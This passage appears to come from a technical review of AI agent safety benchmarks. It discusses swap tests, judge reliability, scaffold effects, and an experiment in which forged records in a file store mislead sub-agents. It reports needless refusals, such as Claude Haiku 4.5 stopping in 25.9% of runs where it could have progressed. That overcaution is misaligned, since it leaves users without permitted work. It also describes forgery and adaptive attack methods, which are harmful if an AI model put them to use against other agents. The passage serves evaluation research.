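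Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview was much less harmful than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was only somewhat less harmful than DeepSeek V3.2. On a subset of 224 runs per model, for which the researchers report exact rates, the share of unsafe runs fell from 83.5% to 45.1% between the two Gemini versions and from 63.8% to 58.9% between the two DeepSeek versions. Chance is very unlikely to explain the Gemini drop but could explain the DeepSeek one (p ≈ 0.3), though the full set of scenarios is large enough to detect a real change of that size.

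To check that the results did not depend on one judging model, Jia and colleagues had GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each judge the runs. Their chart of the 12 models shows the average of the four judges' rates, with a bar from the lowest rate to the highest. The bars show only how much the rate depends on the judge, so they are not confidence intervals. Even if the judges agree and the bar is short, a new set of scenarios could give quite a different rate.

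Most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of runs, but they agreed less about some kinds of harm. GPT-5.4 rated slow response to correction and hard-to-audit work among the less frequent failures, but Llama 4 Maverick marked about 85% of the runs in each of these categories unsafe, more than in any other category.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, since they may share the same mistakes. Pairs of people independently labelled 160 runs and agreed on 80% of them, and their individual labels matched GPT-5.4's verdict 78% of the time. Many borderline runs therefore have no clear answer. Like other false alarms, judging errors mostly cancel out when models are compared, unless the judge is lenient towards one model's style. DeepSeek V3.2 was both a judge and one of the models under test.

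The simulated tools provided a useful check on the judges by recording whether the agent called a tool that the scenario forbade. This record agreed with each judge on 81% to 85% of runs. It tended to show slightly more harm than the judges found in the safest models and slightly less in the most harmful ones, perhaps because an agent can also act unsafely without calling a forbidden tool.

### Models that look safe because they fail

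A model can have a low harm rate because it recognises attacks or because it is too incompetent to carry them out. Suppose the purchasing company's single agent runs on model A, which is deceived by the fraudster in 10% of inboxes and pays him in 90% of those cases. Its harm rate is 9%. Model D is deceived in 30% of inboxes but often fills in the bank's payment form incorrectly, so it pays him in only 20% of those cases. Its harm rate is 6%, so D would look safer than A in a test that counted only unsafe payments.

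Testing both models on inboxes with no fraudulent invoices would reveal the problem, because D would also fail to pay most genuine invoices. The company would also learn that D's low harm rate may not last. If the bank simplified its form and D could complete 90% of payments, D's harm rate would rise to 27% without any change in the model.

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, an earlier benchmark, measured this kind of failure directly. They ran seven models in the OpenHands scaffold on 356 tasks with real tools in a sandbox, apparently once per task. Between 35% and 49% of the tasks ended before the agent reached the point at which it could do harm, typically because it failed to log in, find its way around a website or use a tool correctly. The researchers left these tasks out when they calculated harm rates, so the harm rate over all tasks is the product

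P(unsafe) = P(agent reaches the risk) × P(unsafe, given that it reaches the risk).

The table shows four of the models. For the "judged unsafe" columns, GPT-4.1 read the record of each run and counted both attempted and completed harm. A script checked the final state of the files and websites, so it counted only completed harm. The formula gives the values in the column for all tasks.

| Model | Failed before the risk | Judged unsafe, of tasks that reached it | Judged unsafe, of all tasks | Unsafe final state, of tasks that reached it | Correctly completed |
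|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 29.6% | 49.1% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 34.3% | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32.1% | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 72.7% | 41.2% | 32.3% | 17.3% |

Once both models have reached the risk, DeepSeek-R1 is judged unsafe ten percentage points more often than GPT-5. It looks slightly safer over all tasks only because it failed before reaching the risk on more of them.

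The two ways of measuring harm also give different results for o3-mini, which had the highest rate of judged unsafe behaviour among the seven models but the lowest rate of unsafe final states. It completed the fewest tasks correctly. One would expect this pattern from a model that often tries to do harm and fails. Incapacity may not explain the whole gap, because the scripts miss harm that leaves no trace in the files, such as some offensive content. The judge also called 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs safe when the script had found actual harm, compared with 7% for o3-mini, so the judged rates probably understate Sonnet 4's unsafe behaviour more than o3-mini's.

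Vijayvargiya and colleagues report significance tests but no confidence intervals for these rates. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had significantly lower rates of unsafe behavior than the other four models, while the differences within each group could be due to chance.

If tasks that failed early are left out, two models' harm rates may cover different tasks, because a weak model may reach the risky step only on easy tasks while a strong one also reaches it on hard ones. It would be fairer to compare the models on the tasks where both reached that step, and to report separately how often each did.

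A model's low harm rate is not always due to incapacity. When Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge task completion on their subset of runs, the less harmful models generally completed more of their work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved unsafely in 0.9% of runs and made full or partial progress in 53.6%, compared with 92.9% and 16.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between harm and completion was −0.85. The design of the scenarios may explain some of this correlation, because acting unsafely often means abandoning the assigned task, for example by approving a permit that the agent was only supposed to review. The relationship can also go the other way. In the earlier ClawsBench, the model that completed the most tasks tied for the most unsafe actions.

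A completion rate doesn't distinguish careful refusal from needless refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved unsafely in 3.6% of the runs, but in 25.9% it refused or stopped when it could have made progress safely. GLM-5.1 behaved unsafely in 16.1% of runs and needlessly refused or stopped in 8.9%. A company choosing between them would have to decide how much unfinished work it would accept to avoid one unsafe action.

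Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent finishes the harmful action, but they report no completion rates for OpenClaw. Their records suggest that Sonnet 4.6 often recognised attacks. For the other models, the attack success rates don't show how much of the difference comes from caution and how much from failing to finish the action.

### Which decision made the difference?

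When one model does everything, replacing it changes every decision at once. The new model may read the emails differently, doubt different claims, choose other tools and check its work more or less often. The harm rate measures the combined result, which is what a company needs if it plans to deploy that exact combination, but it does not show which decision to fix.

SafeSearch's two simpler scaffolds are a search workflow and tool calling. In the search workflow, the software does the searching, so every model receives the same pages, and differences in harm come from how the models use them. With tool calling, the model also decides whether to search, and one that answers from memory never sees the unreliable page. Two models could therefore differ in harm under tool calling because one judges sources better or because it searches less.

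Records of individual runs can suggest why models respond differently to the same attack. In one OpenClaw attack, a script that looked harmless secretly changed a trusted settings file. GPT-5.1 did not notice the change and used the new values. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed it but blamed a data-entry error and used the values anyway. Sonnet 4.6 checked the file after running the script, traced the change to the script and refused to use the new values. The three models seem to differ in whether they notice a change and whether they look for its cause.

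Jia and colleagues applied this approach to 170 unsafe runs to find the earliest unsafe decision in each. In 93 of them, that decision came within the model's first two turns. The most common cause, in 48 runs, was weak reasoning about what the agent was authorized to do. Because the researchers examined only unsafe runs, and 50 of the 170 came from Llama 3.3 70B, these counts can't be used to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs or explain why one model is safer than another.

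Records show where two runs diverge, but not whether the decision made at that point caused the harm. If GPT-5.1 had noticed the changed settings, it might still have accepted them, as Gemini did. To find out, a tester would have to change how the model checks files without changing its other decisions, which can't be done by replacing the whole model.

The same limit applies if the purchasing company later splits its single agent into a reader, a planner and an executor. If model B paid the fraudster more often than model A when each ran the whole agent, B might be a poor reader that believes false claims, or a good reader that pays without checking the supplier records. In the second case, B could be a safe reader, but the single-agent test would have led the company to reject it.

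## Whether a difference between models survives a change in the fixed parts

A swap test gives the difference in harm rate between two models for one set of fixed parts F, meaning the prompts, tools, attacks, judge and code that both models share:

d(F) = h(B; F) − h(A; F).

Changing the fixed parts of the system can make the difference between two models shrink, disappear or change sign. Keeping those parts the same tests both models under the same conditions, but those conditions may suit one model better.

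### Fixed parts have a history

A team adjusts its prompts to suit the model it already uses. Whoever wrote the purchasing company's summary template fixed the instructions that reader A misunderstood, but had no reason to change one that only reader B would misunderstand. A therefore has an unmeasured advantage in a swap test.

Attack tests tend to favour the new model, because testers select and refine the attacks on the model they already have. CLAWSAFETY did so in part with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and SafeSearch with a small Qwen model.

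The judge may also be one of the models under comparison. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether six models refused the right requests, then checked a sample of its verdicts with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six. By the study's counts, the two judges agreed on 95.4% of the verdicts about the other models' answers and 91.6% of those about Opus's own. Opus may have favoured itself, or its answers may have been harder to classify. A company can avoid this overlap by choosing a judge that is neither the old model nor the new one, and preferably from another provider. The same applies to a model that plays the user.

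The test code can also favour one model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used a pipeline built mainly with Opus 4.6. All six models ran through the same code, and the main result was smaller but still held without Opus. But small choices about how to format prompts and read answers may still suit Opus, so the paper calls for a replication with a pipeline built using another model.

The measured effect of a scaffold can depend a good deal on how the researcher scores answers the software cannot read. With one scaffold, the software could not extract a multiple-choice answer from 5.7% of Opus's responses. That scaffold appeared to lower Opus's safety score by 14.7 points if the researcher counted those responses as unsafe and by 10.7 points if they were left out.

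### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the most direct test of whether model differences survive a change of scaffold. The researcher preregistered it, which means publishing the hypotheses, the analysis plan and an equivalence margin of two points before collecting the data. Six models answered the same 2,617 test items in four ways:

- **Direct.** The model gets the question in a single call.
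- **ReAct.** The model reasons in steps and may use a calculator, a scratchpad or a text search.
- **Critic.** The same model, with a different prompt, reviews the first answer, and the first agent may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The items tested social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Because they tested answers to questions rather than actions such as payments, the study provides little evidence about how often an agent would do harm with real tools.

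The researcher analysed 60,112 scored answers out of 62,808 collected and published a list of departures from the plan. For example, the original sycophancy items turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so the researcher replaced them. The researcher also left out 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

Averaged over models and items, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). The effects of ReAct and the critic are statistically significant but within the two-point margin. The critic had larger effects on individual tests, lowering the bias score by about 7.6 points and raising the truthfulness score by 4.1, so a company that looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that adding a critic makes no practical difference to safety.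 Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test were equivalent to direct answering within the margin.

Averaging also hides differences between models. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. Gemini is missing because its answers came from the wrong version.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
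| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The overall change of 0.4 points is close to zero only because the large changes for Opus and Llama 4 cancel out. A swap test compares models within a column, so those differences matter more than each model's change between columns. An operator replacing Llama 4 with Opus would measure an improvement of 38 points with direct calls and 2.4 points with map-reduce. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Opus would appear to improve the score by 6.5 points with direct calls and worsen it by 13.6 points with map-reduce. The 6.5-point gap is small enough that chance may explain part of it.

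### Why map-reduce changed the scores

Much of the map-reduce effect came from lost information. Most of the items were multiple-choice, and splitting a question usually removed the answer options. In a traced sample, the options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The final call still had the full question, but it worked from answers that other calls had written without seeing the options.

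The researcher tested this explanation by giving the options back to every call, on 200 bias and truthfulness items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. Missing options explain only part of the drop. The test also left out the sycophancy items, on which Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason for Opus's fall on those items. When Opus split up a sycophancy item, it carried the user's political leaning, values or opinions into the sub-questions about half the time. It resisted agreeing 18.7% of the time on the items where it did this and 46.0% of the time on the rest. This is a correlation, and the items on which Opus mentions politics may be harder.

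Dropped options are a fault that looks like a property of the model. The purchasing assistant could have a similar fault if its software cut the sender's address from long emails before passing them to the reader. Both readers would lose the address, but this would do more harm to the performance of a reader that relies on it to spot fraud.

The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. In a follow-up experiment, the researcher ran 300 bias questions through a chain of four calls and changed only how strongly the instructions told the model to look for bias. Between the mildest and the most aggressive wording, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.0% for Opus and from 89.3% to 66.7% for Mistral. Replacing Mistral with Opus would therefore gain about 6 points under the mildest wording and 27 under the most aggressive. Under the most aggressive wording, models more often answered that nobody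 could tell, even where the passage contained the answer. The researcher reports no significance tests, but Mistral's fall of 22.6 points on 300 questions is far larger than chance would usually produce.

### Changing how the answers are scored

An early version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* scored the refusal items by searching for refusal keywords instead of using the planned judging model. Switching to the judge changed four of five exploratory findings. One measure of how DeepSeek handles borderline requests had worsened by 14.2 points under the keyword search but improved by 3.6 under the judge. A 28.6-point loss of agreement between answers disappeared. The fifth finding, a large fall in needless refusals under map-reduce, held with both methods. The keyword search probably did badly because agents write long answers, which can contain a refusal phrase without being refusals.

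Which model does better can also depend on the question format. On 70 sycophancy items in multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 resisted agreeing 57.1% of the time and Opus 42.1%. When the models wrote their own answers to the same items, Opus led by the same 15 points, 75.0% to 60.0%. But the sample is small, and Opus was ahead on the full set of 500 multiple-choice items. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the written ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring.

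Faults in the scaffold and the scoring can also hide each other. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a benchmark score as S(m, c, j), for model m in scaffold c under scorer j. They examined ComtradeBench, in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. The original scaffold did nearly all of this itself, including retrying failed downloads. The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the agent's own log, so a list of invented records received the same score as the correct one. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

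Zhang and colleagues then tested seven models with each combination of old and new scaffold and old and new scorer:

- Scoring against the true records, while keeping the old scaffold, left all the models tied because the scaffold had produced identical submissions for them.
- Handing the decisions to the models, while keeping the old scorer, let the models behave differently, but the scorer graded those differences wrongly.
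- With both changes, the models separated clearly. In an eight-model comparison under these conditions, scores ranged from 0.974 to 0.000.

A swap test may therefore find no difference because the scaffold makes all the decisions that matter, as with the bank tool that refuses unknown accounts. ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, is an extreme case. Its scaffold and scorer were in place before they formed their hypothesis. They also audited τ-bench, a better-known test of customer-service agents, and found that switching among its four scaffolds changed the ranking of the models and shifted the same model's reward by up to 0.267.

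### Changing the architecture or the instructions

Most of these measurements concern answers or task success, but in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured harmful actions. They gave the same harmful requests, taken from three benchmarks covering web browsers, desktop computers and code, to 13 architectures, from a single agent to teams with a coordinator and several specialists.

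In the browser tests, GPT-4o working alone completed 10 of 100 harmful tasks. When a coordinating agent divided the work between two specialists, all running on GPT-4o, the system completed 38. The lone agent refused 75 requests at the planning stage and the team refused 40, probably because each specialist saw only a harmless-looking fragment of the task. They completed ordinary tasks at similar rates, 93% and 95%, so a test of usefulness would not have detected the change. Using more agents did not always increase harm, since a coordinator that passed one step at a time to a single executor completed only 3 harmful tasks.

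The architecture can also change the gap between two models. On the browser tasks, Qwen3-VL completed 9% of harmful tasks alone and 40% with two specialists, while Llama-70B went from 27% to 42%. Replacing Llama-70B with Qwen3-VL would lower harm by 18 points in a lone agent and by 2 in the team. Newer models varied less across architectures, and GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in all of them on the browser tasks. The low harm on the desktop tasks is harder to interpret because the agents completed only 0% to 2% of the ordinary tasks, so they may have been too incapable to do much harm.

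*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied the instructions as well as the model. A coding agent had to solve four problems in astronomy and genomics by finding and running a specialist program. The paper tested every combination of four levels of information about that program, from nothing to a full recipe, three ways of reasoning, four instructions about checking the answer, three time limits and three sizes of Qwen3.5, for a total of 432 configurations per problem.

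Wiedmann and colleagues measured agents' success on scientific problems and did not test safety. Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts. Of the five settings, information had the largest effect, larger than the choice of model. This ranking depends on the options tested. Going from no information to a full recipe is a big step, and all three models came from one family, so a swap between families might have mattered more. More time helped only agents that had enough information or a capable enough model to use it, so comparing two models under a short time limit could miss the larger model's advantage.

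### Separating the model from the scaffold

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, gives a way to say how far a result depends on the conditions of the test. It treats each score as a sum of contributions and estimates how much each one varies. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to agent leaderboards. For a given benchmark, they write the log-odds that an agent solves a task as

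average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold).

The first three contributions after the average describe how hard the task is, how good the model is and how good the scaffold is. Each product describes a special fit, such as a model that does unusually well in one scaffold. If every model is tested on the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

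R = V(model) / [V(model) + V(task × model)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t·s)],

where V is the variance of each contribution. R runs from 0, where the ranking reflects only the conditions of the test, to 1, where it would stay the same under new tasks and new scaffolds of the same kind.

- V(model) is the part the tester wants to measure, the lasting difference between models.
- V(task × model)/t is the error from tasks that happen to suit particular models. It shrinks as the tester adds tasks.
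- V(model × scaffold)/s is the error from scaffolds that happen to suit particular models. Only more scaffolds can shrink it.
- V(rest)/(t·s) covers everything else, including variation between identical reruns.

Task difficulty and the general quality of the scaffolds do not appear in the difference between models, because they shift every model's score by the same amount on the log-odds scale and so do not change the ranking.

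Suppose the variances are 1 for the model, 2 for task × model, 0.8 for model × scaffold and 3.29 for the rest. (The first three are invented. The last is fixed by the statistical model that Hardy and colleagues use.)

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.76 |
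| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.89 |

Ten times as many tasks barely help, because the 0.8 for model × scaffold is still divided by the number of scaffolds, which is only two. Running half as many tasks in twice as many scaffolds takes the same number of runs and does better.

The calculation changes if the tester wants to rank complete systems, each consisting of a model and its scaffold. The scaffold's quality and its fit with the model then count as part of what the tester is measuring:

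R(system) = [V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold)] / [the same sum + (V(task × model) + V(task × scaffold) + V(rest))/t].

Adding tasks reduces all the error in this formula. If V(scaffold) is 0.3 and V(task × scaffold) is 2.5, 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.93 for systems, compared with 0.68 for models tested in two scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast in real data, mainly 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models. They estimated that adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of any model ranking by at most about 0.10. For the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

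The benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of how models and scaffolds interact are uncertain. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. The study measured task success, and harm could behave differently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calculated a similar coefficient for a combined safety score over its four tests and got 0.25, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to support a conclusion. The paper also found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in its results and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. That 0.5% is the scaffold's general effect, which cancels out when models are compared, so it doesn't rule out interactions between particular models and scaffolds like those that reversed the order of Opus and GPT-5.2.

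When the purchasing company compares readers A and B in one pipeline, it measures the difference between the readers plus the difference in how well they fit that pipeline. If the company has only that pipeline, it doesn't need to separate the two because it is choosing between systems, and adding inboxes makes its answer more precise. If it wants to approve B for a dozen pipelines in different departments, it needs to test several of them, even if that leaves fewer inboxes for each.

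### Keeping the old prompts or retuning them

The tester must decide whether to adapt the fixed parts to the new model, and must make the same decision for prompts and attacks.

| Policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Keep the old prompts | What happens if the model changes and nobody adjusts anything? |
| Retune the prompts for the new model | How safe can the new model be in this job, given a fair amount of work? |
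| Keep the old attacks | Do attacks that already exist work better or worse after the change? |
| Develop new attacks against each model | What can an attacker achieve who studies the model in use? |

Keeping the old prompts takes little effort and lets testers attribute the result to the swap alone. It is also realistic when a provider retires a model at short notice or changes it silently. But it can lead testers to reject a good model because the old prompts don't suit it, as may have happened with the specialised science agents that did worse after moving to GPT-5.

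Retuning takes engineering time for every candidate, and the result depends on how much time the engineers spend. Reader A's template may reflect a year of small repairs, so an afternoon's work on B's would not be a fair match. The tester should therefore set a limit in advance, in hours or test runs, and allow the same amount of further tuning for A. The engineers also need separate inboxes for tuning and testing. If they rewrite the template while studying the 18 inboxes on which only B paid the fraudster, B will do well on those 18 whether or not it has become safer.

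Retuning also makes it harder to say what caused a change, because the model and the prompt now change together. Running both readers with both templates solves this. Suppose the company does so on 200 fresh inboxes, with these invented harm rates:

| | Old template | Template rewritten for B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 3% | 2% |
| Reader B | 11% | 4% |

Replacing only the reader raises harm by eight points. Replacing the reader and the template together raises it by one point, which is within the company's margin, although 200 inboxes are too few to confirm that. The new template also reduces harm with A, so the safest choice is to keep A and adopt the template written for B. The company would not have found this by testing only the two configurations it was considering.

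### Keeping the old attacks or developing new ones

Reusing old attacks makes a test easy to repeat and allows a paired comparison, because both models face the same inboxes. This policy suits a company that mostly receives mass-produced fraud. Hagag and colleagues followed it when they gave every architecture the same harmful requests. Their results therefore show how the architectures handle a standard request, but an attacker who knew that a system split its work between specialists might phrase the request to exploit that.

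When attackers can adapt, reusing old attacks can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose attacks developed against reader A succeed 20% of the time on A and 8% on B, while attacks developed against B succeed 6% of the time on A and 24% on B. A test that uses only the attacks developed against A shows B as safer by 12 percentage points. If each reader faces the attacks developed against it, B is worse by 4 points. CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described earlier, show how much a determined effort can change the results.

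New attacks take a lot of work to develop, and their success rate depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as the model's weakness. If the testers work on attacks against A for a week and against B for a day, B will look safer. They should put the same effort into each, use the same methods, and report how much effort that was. They should also develop the attacks on one set of tasks and measure them on another. Even then, a low success rate only shows that these testers did not find a better attack in the time they had. Pairing also becomes harder because the two readers no longer face the same emails. The company can restore it by running both sets of attacks on both readers, which doubles the number of runs.

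The choices of prompts and attacks affect each other. A template rewritten for B might tell the reader to mark unconfirmed bank details, and a fraudster who learns this can write an email claiming the details were confirmed by telephone. If the company retunes the template but tests it only with the old attacks, it measures the defence against frauds that were not designed to get around the new template.

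## Experiments that replace the model in one role

When an agent's work is split among several roles, a tester can replace the model in one role and keep the others the same. Wang and Mannby ran a closely controlled experiment of this kind. As in the purchasing assistant, one model reads untrusted files and another decides what to do with the first model's report. Wang and Mannby conclude that a multi-agent system is only as safe as its weakest agent, which is a broader claim than their data support.

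### A forged record among genuine ones

The experiment uses 180 short passages from an invented story, each with a question that has two possible answers. In one passage, a person designs a treaty, someone with a similar name surveys a nearby road, and the question is who designed the treaty. A model can't have learned the answer in training, and both names appear in the passage, so it can't answer by picking the only name there.

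The passage sits in a store of files, to which the researchers add forged documents that support the wrong name. They leave the genuine record in place, so a careful reader can still find the right answer. Most forgeries carry the same two giveaways: an earlier date than the record they claim to correct, and no reference line of the kind that every genuine record has. There were several types:

- **Archivist's note:** a signed comment claiming that the true record had been misread.
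- **Correction:** a notice that someone has amended the earlier record.
- **Correction without giveaways:** the same notice with both flaws removed.
- **Repetition:** several later sources that repeat the false claim.
- **Combined:** the note, the correction and the repetition together, as five documents in a store of 35 files.

The researchers also tried a forgery that gave the reading model an explicit instruction, which the models resisted wherever it was tested.

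In each system, an *orchestrator* model receives the question and gives the answer. It either searches the store itself or delegates the search to a *sub-agent*, a second model that reports back. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the weaker sub-agent. Codex used GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra in those roles. The third system was a reference harness, a 200-line program that Wang and Mannby wrote so that they could control every part. They ran it with eight pairs of models.

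Wang and Mannby had to force the orchestrator to delegate. In Claude Code they took away its file tools, and in Codex, which has no setting for this, they told it to delegate and checked each run. The results therefore apply to an orchestrator that doesn't look at the files itself. A weaker sub-agent may also be less typical than the paper suggests. They write that both products use a cheaper sub-agent by default, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file-search agent normally runs on the same model as the main conversation.

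The outcome is a *harmful revision*, in which the system answers correctly without the forgery and gives the attacker's answer with it. If a system sometimes guessed, some of its correct answers would change to the attacker's answer by chance and look like successful attacks. Changes in the other direction would not offset these because the measure doesn't count them. The test therefore needs a control without a forgery.

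### What each control excludes

| Condition | Result | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker sub-agent, no forgery in the store | 0/180 in each product | The weaker model garbles ordinary records |
| Same model in both roles | 0/180 in Claude Code, 1/180 in Codex, 11/540 in the reference harness | Delegation is harmful in itself |
| Weaker sub-agent | 20/180, 44/180 and 553/900 in the same three systems | (the effect to be explained) |
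| Sub-agent receives the instructions that the orchestrator gets when working alone | No count reported | The orchestrator's own wording causes the errors |
| Weaker model answers alone | 22/180 for Haiku 4.5, 58/180 for GPT-5.6-terra | The errors come from the weaker model alone |
| Identical report delivered by another route | 102/120 as a sub-agent's result, 18/39 as a message from a peer | The text alone determines whether a model believes it |

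The figures for the two products come from the archivist's note, and those for the reference harness come from repetition. The test of delivery routes counted how often models accepted a forged report.

Changing from an equal sub-agent to a weaker one replaces one model. Comparing an orchestrator that works alone with one that delegates also adds a role to the pipeline. Harmful revisions were rare with an equal sub-agent, which is good evidence that the choice of reader caused most of the harm in these cells.

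The totals for the reference harness mix different pairs of models, so the like-for-like comparisons are more informative. Each count is out of 180.

| Orchestrator | Same model as sub-agent | Weaker sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | GPT-4o mini 98, GPT-3.5 Turbo 118, gpt-oss-20b 148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | GPT-4o mini 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | GPT-5-nano 92 |

Wang and Mannby say the effect grows steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker. But they sort the pairs only into "weak" and "same", and gpt-oss-20b, which did worst, is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and generally more capable. A sub-agent may therefore be easily fooled by repetition without being weak in general.

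Delegating to an equal model also did slight harm. The three orchestrators made no harmful revisions in 540 runs when they read the store themselves, but made 11 in 540 when they delegated to copies of themselves. If the runs were independent, the chance of all 11 changes going towards harm would be about 0.001. The rise of two percentage points is small, but it equals the purchasing company's entire margin.

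The control for instructions is the weakest part of the evidence. An orchestrator that delegates writes the sub-agent's instructions and usually asks for a summary of what the store contains, while an orchestrator working alone has to choose between two named answers. The researchers could give the sub-agent the two-answer prompt only in the reference harness, and they describe this control without reporting its result. The concern is realistic, because *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search agents, found that orchestrators often add details that the user never gave. When GPT-5 delegated questions about books published after its training data ended, only 4% to 6% of what it added about the medium was correct.

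Instructions matter less when a tester compares two sub-agents under the same orchestrator, because the orchestrator writes its first request before seeing output from either one. Later requests may differ because they respond to what the sub-agent reported. The swap causes that difference, so the comparison should include it.

The test of delivery routes shows that the scaffold contributes to the harm. The researchers sent models a byte-identical forged report and changed only how it arrived. Models accepted it 85% of the time as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time as a message from a peer agent. In a version broken down by model, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the report from a peer but did accept it from a sub-agent. The same swap would probably increase harm less in a scaffold that presented reports as peer messages.

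### Is a system only as safe as its weakest model?

The full results show how far the "weakest agent" conclusion holds. Each count is the number of harmful revisions out of 180, unless the table gives another total. A dash means Wang and Mannby did not run that condition.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | With weaker sub-agent | With equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
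| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, correction without giveaways | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without giveaways | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |
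| Reference harness, combined | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Reference harness, repetition | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

Wang and Mannby write that strong orchestrators reading the store themselves made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials, but those trials come from four of the table's eleven rows. Over the whole table, orchestrators working alone made 686 harmful revisions in 2,340 trials, or 29%. Codex, working alone, accepted the correction notice on 172 of 180 facts. Replacing its sub-agent with a weaker model could hardly make that result worse, so a company that saw no rise could not conclude that the weaker model was safe.

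The researchers recognise this limit. They say delegation causes harm when a careful model would catch the forgery but the model reading the files does not. This excludes forgeries that fool every model and forgeries that fool none, such as repetition in Codex.

Three rows include a test of the weaker model alone, and the system's harm rate closely matches that model's in only one of them. With the archivist's note in Claude Code, the system failed on 20 facts and Haiku alone on 22. In Codex the counts were 44 and 58, a difference that chance might explain (p ≈ 0.10 in a paired test). With the combined forgery, the system failed on 75 facts and Haiku alone on 136. The two outcomes differed on 97 facts, and on 79 of those Haiku alone failed and the system didn't, which chance can't plausibly explain. The system's harm rate with this forgery was about halfway between the two models' rates.

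There are at least two possible reasons. Opus 5 may have rejected some of Haiku's bad reports, or Haiku may have made fewer mistakes when asked to summarise the store than when asked to choose between two names. The missing result for matched instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

The system also failed on different facts. If it simply inherited the weaker model's errors, it should fail mostly where that model fails alone.

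| System and forgery | System's failures where the weaker model also failed alone | Number expected if unrelated | System's failures where the weaker model was right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 5 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 20 | 14.2 | 24 |
| Claude Code, combined | 57 | 56.7 | 18 |

Only the Codex overlap is larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.04). With the combined forgery, knowing that Haiku had failed on a fact did not help predict whether the system would fail on it too. For example, the purchasing company could not run reader B alone on its 200 inboxes and expect the pipeline to fail on the same ones as reader B.

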